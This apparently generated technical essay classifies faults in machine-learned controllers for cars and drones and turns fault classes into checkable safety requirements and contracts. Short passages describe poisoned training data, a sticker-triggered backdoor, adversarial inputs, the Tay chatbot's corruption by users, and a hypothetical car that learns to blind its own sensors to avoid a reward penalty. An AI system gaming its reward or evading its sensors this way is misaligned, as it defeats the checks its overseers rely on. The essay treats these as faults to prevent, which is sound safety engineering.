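# Specifying safety requirements for machine-learned controllers in embedded systems by fault class

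## Neural controllers and the vocabulary of faults

A neural controller is a trained neural network whose outputs directly determine the commands to a physical system's actuators, such as its motors, brakes, valves or control surfaces. An embedded neural controller runs on a small computer inside the machine. Researchers have used such networks to steer cars and fly drones. If a failure could injure someone, the developer has to write down beforehand what the controller must do and must never do, then produce evidence that it complies.

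Dependability engineering studies whether people can justifiably trust the service a system delivers. It classifies the causes of failure mainly by whether they are accidental or intentional and whether they arise during development or use. Organising a neural controller's safety requirements by these classes is a proposal that combines existing ideas, not an established method. It uses a vocabulary that engineers developed for conventional hardware and software.

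### The control loop

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives a model of the control loop that fits most embedded controllers. Every *T* seconds, a sampler reads the state of the plant (the physical system under control), and the network turns that reading into a command. The actuator receives the command at the start of the next period and holds it until the period ends. Meanwhile, the plant's state keeps changing, and the sampler takes its next reading from the new state.

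The command in force is therefore always based on a reading between one and two periods old. In their example, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the period *T* is one second and the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they approach head-on, the distance between them can shrink by 2,600 feet between a reading and the end of the command derived from it.

Other loops run much faster, on modest hardware. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks to control two standard test systems, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor drone. The drone's network receives twelve state variables and sets the thrust of four rotors. The control loops run at 50 or 100 cycles a second. On a 128 MHz microcontroller, the networks used 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds per evaluation,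 less than 2.6% of the control period.

Neural controllers differ in how much conventional control software remains between the network and the motors. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced the whole cascade of controllers in a drone autopilot with a network that outputs motor speed setpoints. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network runs on a computer off the vehicle and outputs a total thrust and desired rotation rates, which conventional controllers on board then track. According to *RAPTOR* (2025), most neural quadrotor control has relied on lower-level controllers of this kind. Both designs count as neural controllers here because the network's output determines what the motors do, although in the second a conventional inner loop still stabilises the drone.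 A network that only labels objects in an image for a hand-written braking rule to act on does not count.

### How the networks acquire their behaviour

Training by imitation is a form of supervised learning, in which the developer pairs each input with a known correct output (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). For a controller, the input is a sensor reading and the output is the command that an expert driver or an existing controller gave in that situation. The training program adjusts the network's weights until its commands come close to the recorded ones. The collision-avoidance system began as a set of lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics. Its developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables in about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous manoeuvre advisory (five options) and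 time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine ranges). Clavière and colleagues point out that the network's expected behaviour is specified only by a set of example points, so nobody has said what the right output is between or beyond them.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert commands. Instead, the developer writes a reward function that scores each step, usually in a simulator, and the training program searches by trial and error for a policy (a mapping from observed states to actions) that collects the most reward over time. The policy network in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and four outputs. It trained for 6 million steps at 100 steps a second, or about 17 hours of simulated flight. The developers used the reward and the conditions that end a training run to obtain separate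 policies for inspection and acrobatic flight; the inspection policy settles faster and works the motors less. A badly written reward therefore affects the controller's behaviour, just as a bad line of code would. Cao and colleagues used a related method, an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to all the weights, scores whole simulated runs and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored better.

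### Fault, error, failure, vulnerability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A *vulnerability* is an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, as when missing shielding lets radiation corrupt a memory cell.

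A fault can remain in a system for years without effect. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates this with a logic gate that should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, but has one input stuck at 0. Nothing goes wrong until both inputs should be 1. Then the gate outputs 0, which is an error, and if the system's decision depends on that output, a failure follows. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and active once it does.

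Some sources use these terms in a different order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, and an error may be a human action. Two competent readers can therefore interpret a requirement that mentions "faults" differently, so a specification has to state which definition it uses.

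In a hypothetical car, a neural network sets the throttle and brakes from camera and speed readings. The team that gathered its training data recorded no lorry standing broadside across the road. The omission is a development fault, and training carries it into the weights, where it lies dormant. When a lorry later blocks the road in this way, the input activates the fault. The values inside the network now correspond to an open road, which is an error. The error reaches the output as a command to hold speed, so the network, as a component, has failed. The network's failure is in turn a fault in the car as a whole, and the chain of fault, error and failure starts again at that level. If a separate radar check overrides the command, the chain ends there; otherwise the car fails to brake and hits the lorry.

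An investigator tracing a failure back to its cause partly chooses where to stop. The cause could be the weights, the missing recordings, the plan for the recordings or the budget behind the plan. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell acknowledge this in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), where they call fault "a concept that serves to stop recursion" and note that the stopping point differs between a repair shop and a developer. Deciding whether the trailer itself, as a condition absent from training, should count as a fault is harder for learned controllers than for older software.

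A real crash partly resembles the example. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode struck a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) describes a camera system that classified targets using a large dataset of images of vehicle rears. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. The car would brake automatically only if camera and radar agreed, and the radar was built to detect vehicles moving in the car's own direction. The car gave no warning and did not brake automatically. The driver did not brake either, though the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

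NHTSA nevertheless identified no defect. No manufacturer it contacted had designed its emergency braking of that period to respond to crossing traffic. The camera system labelled objects for separate braking logic, so it was not a neural controller. Under the 2004 definitions of Avizienis and colleagues, whether the system failed depends on what its function was. They define failure against a system's intended function rather than its written specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail; the fault then lies in the specification. They concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Such disputes will be common for a controller whose specification is a set of examples.

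### Two phases and four means

Avizienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use. Development runs from the first concept to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests. During this phase, faults can come from developers, their tools, production and test facilities, or the physical world. Use begins at acceptance, after which faults can also come from operators and maintainers, suppliers of services such as satellite positioning, and intruders. Maintenance happens during use, but the paper treats it as a development process because whoever modifies a system can introduce new faults.

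Against faults the paper sets four means. Each has a plain counterpart for a neural controller.

- *Fault prevention* stops faults from occurring or entering the system. A data-collection plan that lists the weather and traffic the recordings must contain is one example.
- *Fault removal* reduces their number and severity, for instance when testers find a bad command in simulation and the team corrects the data and retrains.
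- *Fault tolerance* avoids service failures while faults are present. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the controller's inputs or outputs during use, can hand over to a simpler fallback controller.
- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often more will appear and what they are likely to cause.

None of these is enough alone, since people carry out all of them imperfectly, and which one works depends on the class of fault. Redundancy is the clearest example. Two identical computers protect against a worn-out chip, assuming hardware components fail independently. They do not protect against a reproducible development fault, for which the paper calls for separate designs. Two copies of one network on two processors will survive the failure of one processor, but both will command the same speed when faced with the broadside trailer.

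### Eight viewpoints, 31 classes

The taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. In their conference slides *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell lay them out as a tree. The examples below illustrate the viewpoints for a neural controller.

| Viewpoint | Values | Example of each |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development / operational | wrong labels in training data / lens scratched in service |
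| System boundaries | internal / external | worn memory cell / interference on a sensor cable |
| Phenomenological cause | natural / human-made | cosmic-ray strike / wrong calibration value |
| Dimension | hardware / software | cracked solder joint / bug in the code that scales readings |
| Objective | malicious / non-malicious | poisoned training data / mislabelled training data |
| Intent | deliberate / non-deliberate | night driving left out to save money / night recordings lost in a transfer |
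| Capability | accidental / incompetence | a qualified engineer's slip / the same slip by someone unqualified for the job |
| Persistence | permanent / transient | cut wire / brief voltage dip |

Eight two-way choices give 2⁸, or 256, conceivable combinations, but most of them correspond to no fault. Natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, involve no objective, intent or competence, so three of the eight viewpoints do not apply to them, and in the taxonomy they affect only hardware. Malicious faults are deliberate by definition, and the taxonomy does not divide them by competence. All development faults in the tree are internal and permanent.

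The remaining classes number 31. Avizienis and colleagues describe these as the likely combinations, so others may be possible. Eleven arise during development: five classes of human-made software faults, the same five for hardware, and natural production defects. In each set of five, one class is malicious and the other four combine two kinds of intent with two of capability. Another four classes cover natural faults during use, which may be internal or external and permanent or transient. The other 16 are human actions on the system from outside during use, eight on hardware and eight on software.

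Work on learned components already distinguishes hardware failures from other causes of unsafe behavior. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) builds a fault tree for an emergency-braking alert. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes behind it. This one treats insufficient performance of the learned component and random hardware failure as separate basic events because they need separate probability budgets.

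The slides also give rough shares of failures from non-malicious faults. In computer systems such as transaction servers, development faults accounted for about 60% and human interaction for about 20%. In larger, controlled systems such as commercial aircraft and telephone networks, development faults accounted for 15–20% and human interaction for 40–50%. These figures do not cover neural controllers separately, so they cannot be used to determine how often such controllers fail or why. According to a footnote, root-cause analysis often traces the interaction faults back to development. For example, a confusing display may cause an operator's mistake, so one event can belong to two fault classes.

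### What "accidental" and "intentional" mean

The history of the taxonomy explains why these two words cause trouble. In 1980 a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie's synthesis in 1985. Work in those years focused on fault tolerance. A 1992 book added intentional malicious faults to the taxonomy, and intentional faults without malice were added later. The 2001 report had six viewpoints, with a single axis for intent that grouped accidental faults with deliberate but non-malicious ones and separated both from deliberately malicious faults. The 2004 version split that axis into objective, intent and capability.

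The same trained weights could result from different classes of fault. Suppose a training set lacks recordings of rain. If they were lost in a file transfer and nobody noticed, the fault is a mistake, which is non-malicious and non-deliberate. If the team knew about the gap but released the controller anyway because rain trials would have taken three months, the fault is deliberate but non-malicious, which the paper calls a bad decision. If somebody deleted the recordings so that cars would crash, the fault is malicious. Capability is a separate distinction. Either of the first two faults could come from competent people or from people who lacked the skill for the work, and the paper uses "incompetence" only for the latter case.

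In the 2004 taxonomy, the opposite of "accidental" is "incompetent". A competent team's considered decision to skip the rain trials therefore counts as both deliberate and accidental, which few readers would guess. In a later set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie used "intent" for whether a fault is malicious and moved "deliberate" under capability.

From here on, an accidental fault is a natural fault or one that comes from an unintended human action. An intentional fault comes from an intended action, and is malicious if someone wanted to cause harm or non-malicious if it was a knowing trade-off or breach of procedure. The skipped rain trials are therefore an intentional, non-malicious fault. Incompetence is not a separate class because establishing it may take a board of inquiry or a court, and by then it is too late to write a requirement about it.

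In this usage, "intentional" covers both saboteurs and hurried managers, so it will usually need a second adjective, "malicious" or "non-malicious". Deliberate, non-malicious faults are also hard to prohibit. Avizienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has failed, having thought the decision acceptable when they made it. A requirement cannot prevent a team from making decisions it will later regret, but it can oblige the team to record what it left out of the data and why.

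### Safety requirements and the faults they name

In the National Academies report, risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do to stay below that level. Clavière and colleagues cite an aeronautics requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight.

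That number alone doesn't specify which causes the developer has to consider. A controller might meet it for random memory errors but miss it badly for fog. Avizienis and colleagues say that a dependability and security specification must state the "acceptable frequency and severity of service failures for specified classes of faults" and for a given use environment. They list the classes partly so that someone who knows them all can decide which to include. The specification can itself be faulty if its writers overlook a class or describe the environment incompletely.

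Engineers cannot always measure what the rule requires. According to the paper, the probability theory for evaluating safety against accidental development faults, or security against intentional ones, either does not exist or is not widely accepted. A gap in training data is the kind of fault for which a figure like 10⁻⁹ is hardest to defend. The paper describes two ways practitioners deal with this problem. Assessors grade the methods a developer used, and some specifications list the types and number of faults that a system must survive. For example, an aerospace requirement of "fail-operational/fail-safe" means that the system must keep working after one fault and, after another, fail only in ways that do little harm.

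## Fitting the fault classes to training and operation

A developer who wants to list the faults that a neural controller must tolerate, as some aerospace specifications do, will find 31 classes too many to start from. The developer can do most of the sorting by asking when each fault arises and whether somebody intended the action that caused it. Training counts as development because it takes place before acceptance. The table sorts eight common problems by these two criteria.

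| | Development | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | mislabelled training data; a wrong reward | unseen weather; a memory bit flip |
| Intentional | poisoned training data; a hidden trigger | an adversarial input; operator misuse |

For a controller trained by imitation, mislabelled data means recordings paired with the wrong command, perhaps because the camera's clock ran half a second behind the pedal sensor's. A wrong reward reinforces behaviour the developer did not want. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer detect how close it is.

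An attacker poisons training data by adding or altering examples so that the trained network misbehaves. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes an otherwise normal network give the output the attacker chose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs only when they carried a special sticker. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, to change the network's output.

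As with the missing rain recordings, an entry's place depends on what people did. A crude reward moves to the bottom row if the developer knowingly kept it to meet a deadline. If a driver switches the controller on by accident, the fault belongs in the top row, but knowingly using the controller on a road that the manual excludes belongs in the bottom row. Even a bit flip can move if someone causes it deliberately. Avizienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors.

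A backdoor needs an entry in both the development and operation columns, because the attacker plants it during development and the trigger, such as a sticker, appears during operation. An adversarial input also depends on development, because it works only if training left the network oversensitive to small changes. External faults usually do harm only where a vulnerability already exists, so most entries in the operation column have a corresponding entry in the development column. A specification needs requirements for both.

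### Earlier classifications

Others have made these distinctions before, mostly to classify risks or failures. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. Its matrix has two stages, before and after deployment, and four causes: deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, and the system itself ("independently"). The last includes systems that improve themselves until they become dangerous, which is of little concern to someone specifying a brake controller. The matrix also separates the environment from human mistakes, whereas both are accidental in the table above.

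*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) has the closest precedent for that table. It crosses "on purpose" and "by mistake" with the stages before and after deployment, and uses the four boxes to sort AI incidents and worse versions of them that might have happened. "On purpose" there means malice, so a shortcut taken knowingly but without malice would have to go under "by mistake".

MIT's AI Risk Repository applies similar axes to 1,725 risks, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks in *The AI risk repository* (2026). It classifies each risk by the entity that caused it (human or AI), by intent and by timing. An earlier version, *The AI risk repository* (2024), started from Yampolskiy's matrix. The repository defines intent differently from the definition used here. According to MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, an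 intentional risk is due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". A team that skips its rain trials doesn't expect a crash, so a resulting crash would probably count as unintentional under that definition, even though the team knowingly skipped the trials.

The entity axis also fits controllers poorly. If a car brakes too late because of a decision by its network, the failure would probably go under "AI", but a dependability engineer would still have to find out what caused that decision.

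*Astra* (2026) also uses entity, intent and timing, but splits timing into development, deployment and usage. It places gaps in the training data under development and a mismatch between the model's outputs and local conditions under deployment, though for a controller both can describe the same problem.

Siva Kumar and his co-authors, at Microsoft and Harvard, classify failures specifically for machine learning. They list eleven intentional failures, each with an active adversary, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They do not sort failures by when they arise, so poisoning, which happens during training, is listed with attacks on the finished model. The unintentional failures include reward hacking, distribution shift and incomplete testing, although in dependability terms incomplete testing is a shortfall in fault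 removal, not a fault in the system. They wanted a vocabulary that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could share, and they deliberately prescribe no technical remedies.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, comes nearest to applying both distinctions to embedded systems. It states that a learned component may be subject to "accidental or intentional faults, all along its lifecycle". Faults can enter during data collection, model design, training and implementation. The paper identifies two more that appear in operation, namely conditions inconsistent with those in training and adversarial inputs. It covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and excludes cybersecurity, including poisoning.

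Their idea of a design fault includes any human action or choice that could affect the system's safety, such as setting all the network's initial weights to zero. They do not turn the two distinctions into a table or write requirements for each class.

### Burton's causal model

These authors classify causes, while Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces a failure through its stages. He adapts the chain of fault, error and failure in Avizienis and colleagues to a trained network.

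1. A cause, such as a limitation in the training data or the network's architecture, produces an *insufficiency* in the trained model. Poor generalisation is one example.
2. A particular input, the *triggering condition*, exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output.
3. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with radar, may catch the error.
4. If it does not, the error can lead to an unsafe action. Only then has a safety-related failure occurred.

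Burton's model is useful for writing requirements because it links causes to measures. For a pedestrian detector, he pairs an under-specified task with a balanced training set, and judges the result by how much of the operating domain the data cover. He pairs oversensitivity to minor input changes with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on altered inputs. For distributional shift, he lists no design-time measure, only a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which he judges by the share of errors it catches. The model does not cover intent, and Burton leaves faults in the processor or the software that runs the network to existing functional-safety standards.

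That last pairing treats shift as a problem to handle during operation. A developer who blamed the same failure on missing data would have gone back to the training set, so the choice of cause affects how the developer responds.

### Is distribution shift an operational fault?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions represented in training and those met in use. This difference alone does not establish whether the fault arose in training or in operation, so someone has to judge which set of conditions departed from what it should have been.

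The hypothetical car described earlier uses a network to set the throttle and brakes from camera and speed readings. It enters dense fog, which none of the network's training recordings contain, and maintains its speed as it approaches a stationary lorry. An investigator could blame the fog, the recordings or the written description of the operating domain.

Treating the fog as the cause makes it an external fault, and the network's insufficient training on fog becomes the vulnerability that lets the fog cause harm. Delseny and colleagues take roughly this view when they list unfamiliar conditions among the faults that appear during operation. However, it fits poorly with the 2004 taxonomy, which confines natural faults to hardware. The hardware is not faulty here, since the camera captures the fog accurately.

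Fog is better described as an *activation pattern*, Avizienis and colleagues' term for an input that makes a dormant fault active. If fog were itself a fault, so would be a lorry parked across the road, or any other ordinary thing that the controller handles badly. A scratched lens or an ageing sensor also moves the inputs away from those seen in training, but these are hardware faults in the ordinary sense.

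Still, this reading leads to a useful requirement: when visibility falls below 150 metres, the runtime monitor shall detect this within one second and hand over to a fallback controller that slows the car.

If we attribute the shift to the recordings, it is a development fault that use only revealed. Burton's terms suit this reading well: the lack of fog in the recordings is the cause, poor generalisation is the insufficiency and the foggy road is the triggering condition. The requirement then applies to data and tests. The recordings shall include a stated number of hours in each visibility band of the operating domain, and testers shall report the failures in each band separately.

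Treating an absence from the training data as a development fault is reasonable for fog, which every developer knows about, but much less reasonable for a type of vehicle that did not exist when the team trained the network. If every such absence counted as a development fault, every controller would contain an unlimited number of these faults, and no team could satisfy a requirement to prevent them. Salay and colleagues observe that a training set is necessarily incomplete and may under-represent safety-critical cases because these are often rare.

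Attributing the fault to the description of the operating domain makes it a specification fault. If the specification listed clear weather, rain and dusk, but not fog, and the data team recorded all three, the team did what the specification required. The corresponding requirement would be for the developer to derive the operating domain from weather and traffic records for the places where the car will drive, and to revise it when field reports show something new. This reading does not apply if the specification did mention fog and the data team overlooked it.

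Delseny and colleagues argue that the dataset must count as part of the system's specification, because data are sometimes the only way to specify the intended function. A missing recording is then also a gap in the specification. A separate written description of the operating domain avoids this problem and settles most cases, because an investigator can compare the dataset with it.

| Situation | Where the fault lies | Requirement that follows |
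|---|---|---|
| The stated domain includes fog, but the recordings do not | Training data (development) | Record and test every condition in the domain |
| Fog is common where the cars will drive, but the stated domain omits it | Specification (development) | Derive the domain from records of real conditions and revise it |
| The stated domain excludes fog for good reason, and the car meets fog anyway | Use outside the domain (operation) | Detect the fog and hand over to the fallback controller |
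| The condition first appeared after acceptance | Changed environment (operation) | Detect it, then review the domain and retrain if necessary |

If the controller fails in fog even though the domain includes fog and the recordings contain plenty of it, the cause is probably not shift. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls this *generalisation error*, the error to expect on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It reserves *distributional error* for the increase in error when inputs no longer come from that distribution. Testers can estimate this increase by comparing the failure rate on held-back recordings with the rate in the new conditions.

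A car already in fog needs immediate protection, whoever is to blame, and better training recordings can help only the next version of the controller. Unseen weather therefore stays in the operation column of the first table, with a requirement on the training data beside it. The drop in a controller's performance under such conditions has to be measured.

### Retraining and online learning

If the manufacturer retrains the network with added fog recordings, it exposes the controller again to the faults in the development column, because Avizienis and colleagues count maintenance as development. Somebody may mislabel the new recordings, and if the recordings come from customers' cars, an attacker has a new way to poison the training data.

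The old test results are not much use for the retrained network. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different result even from the same data, and that networks with similar behaviour may have very different internal structures. This makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The retrained network may handle fog well but have become worse in rain. A requirement should therefore oblige the manufacturer to repeat the whole acceptance test, including for conditions that the retraining was not meant to affect.

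Installing the new weights can introduce a *reconfiguration fault*, which is Avizienis and colleagues' term for a wrong setting that somebody makes while changing a system in service. If the manufacturer sends a van's weights to a car, the fault is operational, and the network itself may be sound. Retraining cannot prevent this, but the car can by checking the file's version and origin.

Online learning, in which the network keeps adjusting its weights from data it collects in service, is harder to classify. Delseny and colleagues leave it out, noting that it would require various changes to their development process. The rule about maintenance does not settle the matter either. In the 2004 taxonomy, maintenance differs from fault tolerance because it involves an external agent, such as a repairer or someone who reloads software remotely. A network that updates itself has no such agent, and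 no one has decided to accept the weights it has just changed.

A developer could restore the missing decision by having the car collect data but keep using the accepted weights until new ones have passed the tests. This keeps the boundary between development and operation clear, but the result is frequent retraining and hardly online learning.

Alternatively, the developer could accept the learning procedure, together with a limit that holds whatever the weights become. For example, a separate program could cap the throttle whenever radar detects a vehicle within a set distance. A bad update would then count as an operational fault, and the developer would need evidence that the limit contains it. Delseny and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a neural controller with fixed weights, in which a decision block switches to a trusted but less capable controller when it detects an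 error.

Changing the weights in service also makes the system easier to attack, because anyone who can influence the inputs can influence the weights. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite Tay, a Twitter chatbot whose operators used some of its past conversations for further training. Attackers corrupted its later conversations by talking to it as ordinary users. In the two-by-two table, their messages were both inputs in operation and poisoned training data.

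### The form of a requirement

A fault class becomes useful to a developer once it is part of a requirement that someone can check. Avizienis and colleagues describe most of what such a requirement needs. In their account, a specification identifies the expected fault classes and the use environment, states the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, and may require particular techniques for preventing or tolerating faults. A requirement for a neural controller also needs a guarantee about the controller's commands and a list of the evidence an assessor should expect.

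The following requirement for the hypothetical car covers one class. Its figures are only illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Fault class | Accidental development faults: missing or mislabelled recordings |
| Assumed environment | Dry motorway, daylight, visibility of at least 150 m, speed up to 30 m/s, sensors working |
| Guarantee | When a stationary vehicle blocks the lane 100 m ahead, the controller commands a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² within 0.2 seconds |
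| Tolerated rate | At most one violation in 10,000 such encounters |
| Required means | A second person checks a sample of the labels; a radar check can override the network |
| Evidence | Results of the label check; a count of recordings for each condition; 30,000 independent test encounters without a violation |

The guarantee follows from the stopping distance. At 30 m/s the car covers 6 metres in 0.2 seconds and needs another 75 metres to stop at 6 m/s², which leaves 19 metres for any delay in the brakes. The tolerated rate determines the number of tests. If the true rate were one violation in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 independent encounters would be about 5%, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower.

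A failure rate per encounter must still be converted to a rate per hour before it can be compared with a system-level target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that fails on one in 1,000 obstacles. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. Since the same recogniser's hourly rate differs by a factor of 60 between the two, a tolerated rate means little unless the requirement also states the environment.

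### The safety contract

The assumed environment and the guarantee together form a *safety contract*. Burton gives it as a formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

*I* is the set of all possible inputs, *i* is one of them, and ∀ means "for every". *A(i)* is true if the assumptions hold for that input. *M(i)* is the output of the learned system, in which Burton includes any post-processing. *G(i, M(i))* is true if that output satisfies the guarantee for that input. The arrow means "implies", so the whole formula means that the output satisfies the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold.

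For a controller, *i* usually has to be a short history of readings, because a guarantee such as "within 0.2 seconds" covers several control periods. Burton's acceptance criterion for his pedestrian detector similarly refers to sequences of *N* images.

Because of the arrow, the formula is true whenever *A(i)* is false, whatever the controller does. If the assumptions exclude fog, the car can hit a lorry in fog without breaching its contract. A separate requirement therefore has to ensure that something detects when the assumptions stop holding. Burton agrees that a safety case needs an argument on this point, but does not develop one in his paper.

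Nobody can check every possible camera image, so he also gives a probabilistic version:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

*P(G | A)* is the probability that the guarantee *G* holds, given that the assumptions *A* hold. The acceptance criterion, *AC*, is the lowest probability that the developer will accept. If the developer accepts one violation in 10,000 encounters, *AC* is 0.9999. In principle, *P(G | A)* is the total probability of the inputs that satisfy both *A* and *G*, divided by the total probability of the inputs that satisfy *A*. Calculating it requires knowing how often each input occurs in the operating domain, and Burton concedes that nobody can describe these frequencies perfectly for something as complex as driving.

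In practice, testers divide the number of violations by the number of tests in which the assumptions held, and check that one minus this measured failure rate exceeds *AC*. Every test counts equally, so the tests must contain conditions in the same proportions as real use.

If the specification misstates how often a condition occurs, the measured failure rate can be misleading. Suppose a different controller's domain includes rain. It has 9 violations in 9,000 encounters in clear weather and 50 in 1,000 encounters in rain, a measured failure rate of 0.59%. If 30% of real encounters happen in rain instead of 10%, the rate becomes 1.57%. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images would probably not detect this error in the specification, because rain is not a new condition and the training data may contain plenty of it.

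The fault classes affect different parts of the contract. Wrong labels and a wrong reward make *M* give bad outputs even when the assumptions hold. A bit flip in a stored weight replaces *M* with another function after testing. Unseen weather makes *A(i)* false. If the operating domain is badly described, *A* itself is wrong. An attacker chooses *i*, so the frequencies on which *P(G | A)* is based no longer apply.

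### Does every fault merely raise the error rate?

Salay and colleagues raise an objection to sorting faults by class. They examined how machine learning fits ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and wrote of learned components: "All faults can do is to increase the error rate of the deployed component". Whatever the fault, the component gives an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take the same form, so Salay and colleagues concluded that failure analysis needs no special treatment for machine learning. On this view, a specification might set one error rate and ignore the fault classes.

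A single error rate is useful because it is easy to state and concerns the output, which the rest of the car has to deal with. Delseny and colleagues argue that if software standards explicitly covered the random errors of learned models, the specification should include the acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

But Salay and his co-authors were writing about failures, and they take a different position on faults. They recognise faults specific to machine learning in the network's topology, the learning algorithm and the training set. They separate these from faults that only appear to be specific to machine learning. For example, a neuron that randomly changes its connections is really a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. They recommend that the standard require fault-detection tools suited to machine learning. They doubt that better training data alone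 can make the error rate low enough for the most critical functions, and call for fault tolerance as well.

The same rise in the error rate can require different repairs, depending on its cause. If wrong labels caused it, the team corrects them and retrains. If a memory cell has failed, retraining won't help, and the car needs error correction or a new chip. If the weather is outside the operating domain, the immediate remedy is for the car to detect this and slow down.

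The evidence differs even more. As Siva Kumar and colleagues explain, a backdoored network performs well on most inputs, including those the customer holds back for testing. Its measured error rate may therefore look normal, and a requirement that set only an error rate would accept it. An assessor would have to ask who trained the network, where the training data came from and who could have changed the model file.

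A single rate also doesn't show when the errors occur. Burton notes that post-processing may filter out frequent but scattered errors, while consecutive errors can be harder to detect. For a controller that issues ten commands a second, ten wrong commands spread over an hour may do no harm, but ten in a row could hold the throttle open for a second.

Whether a fault is accidental or intentional affects the choice of remedy less than the table suggests. Mohseni and colleagues report that engineering guidelines distinguish safety hazards, such as those from natural disturbances, from security hazards that an adversary creates. Yet they include adversarial training among their safety techniques whether or not an adversary is involved, and Burton considers both sensor noise and deliberate manipulation under robustness, so one remedy may help against both. The evidence still has to differ, because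 testers can estimate how often sensor noise occurs but not how often someone will attack.

The network's error rate is also hard to divide among the classes of development fault. Delseny and colleagues tried to trace faults in the design process to their effects on the system's safety. They found this intractable because training is too opaque and complex, so they turned to intermediate properties such as robustness. A fault tree can give hardware failures and the network's own errors separate probability budgets, as the one for the emergency-braking alert does. But dividing the network's budget between wrong labels and missing fog data would require the kind of tracing that Delseny and colleagues found intractable. The example's limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters therefore has to cover all accidental development faults together, even though each has its own required means and evidence.

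## Accidental faults made during development

To keep the hypothetical car within its limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters, the developer has to look for accidental faults in the stated requirement, the training data, the reward or loss, the training run, and the conversion of the finished network to run on the car's processor. Deliberate trade-offs and sabotage need different requirements.

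### Faults that developers report

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected faults that people made while building neural networks with three popular toolkits. They read 1,059 artefacts: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, and 311 code changes and 271 bug reports or proposed fixes from GitHub. At least two of them labelled each artefact with the root cause of the problem. Only 149 artefacts described a fault specific to neural networks. Most of the rest were ordinary programming errors, had no clear cause or did not concern a fix.

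They then interviewed 20 developers, half of them researchers and half practitioners, which added 226 mentions of faults. This gave 375 instances of 92 types of fault in five groups: the structure of the model, the shape and format of its inputs, training (the largest group), use of graphics processors, and calls to the toolkit. Finally, they asked 21 other developers which of 15 categories they had encountered in their own work. At least half had encountered 13 of the 15. Training data was the most common, at 95%, and 61% of those who rated its severity called it critical.

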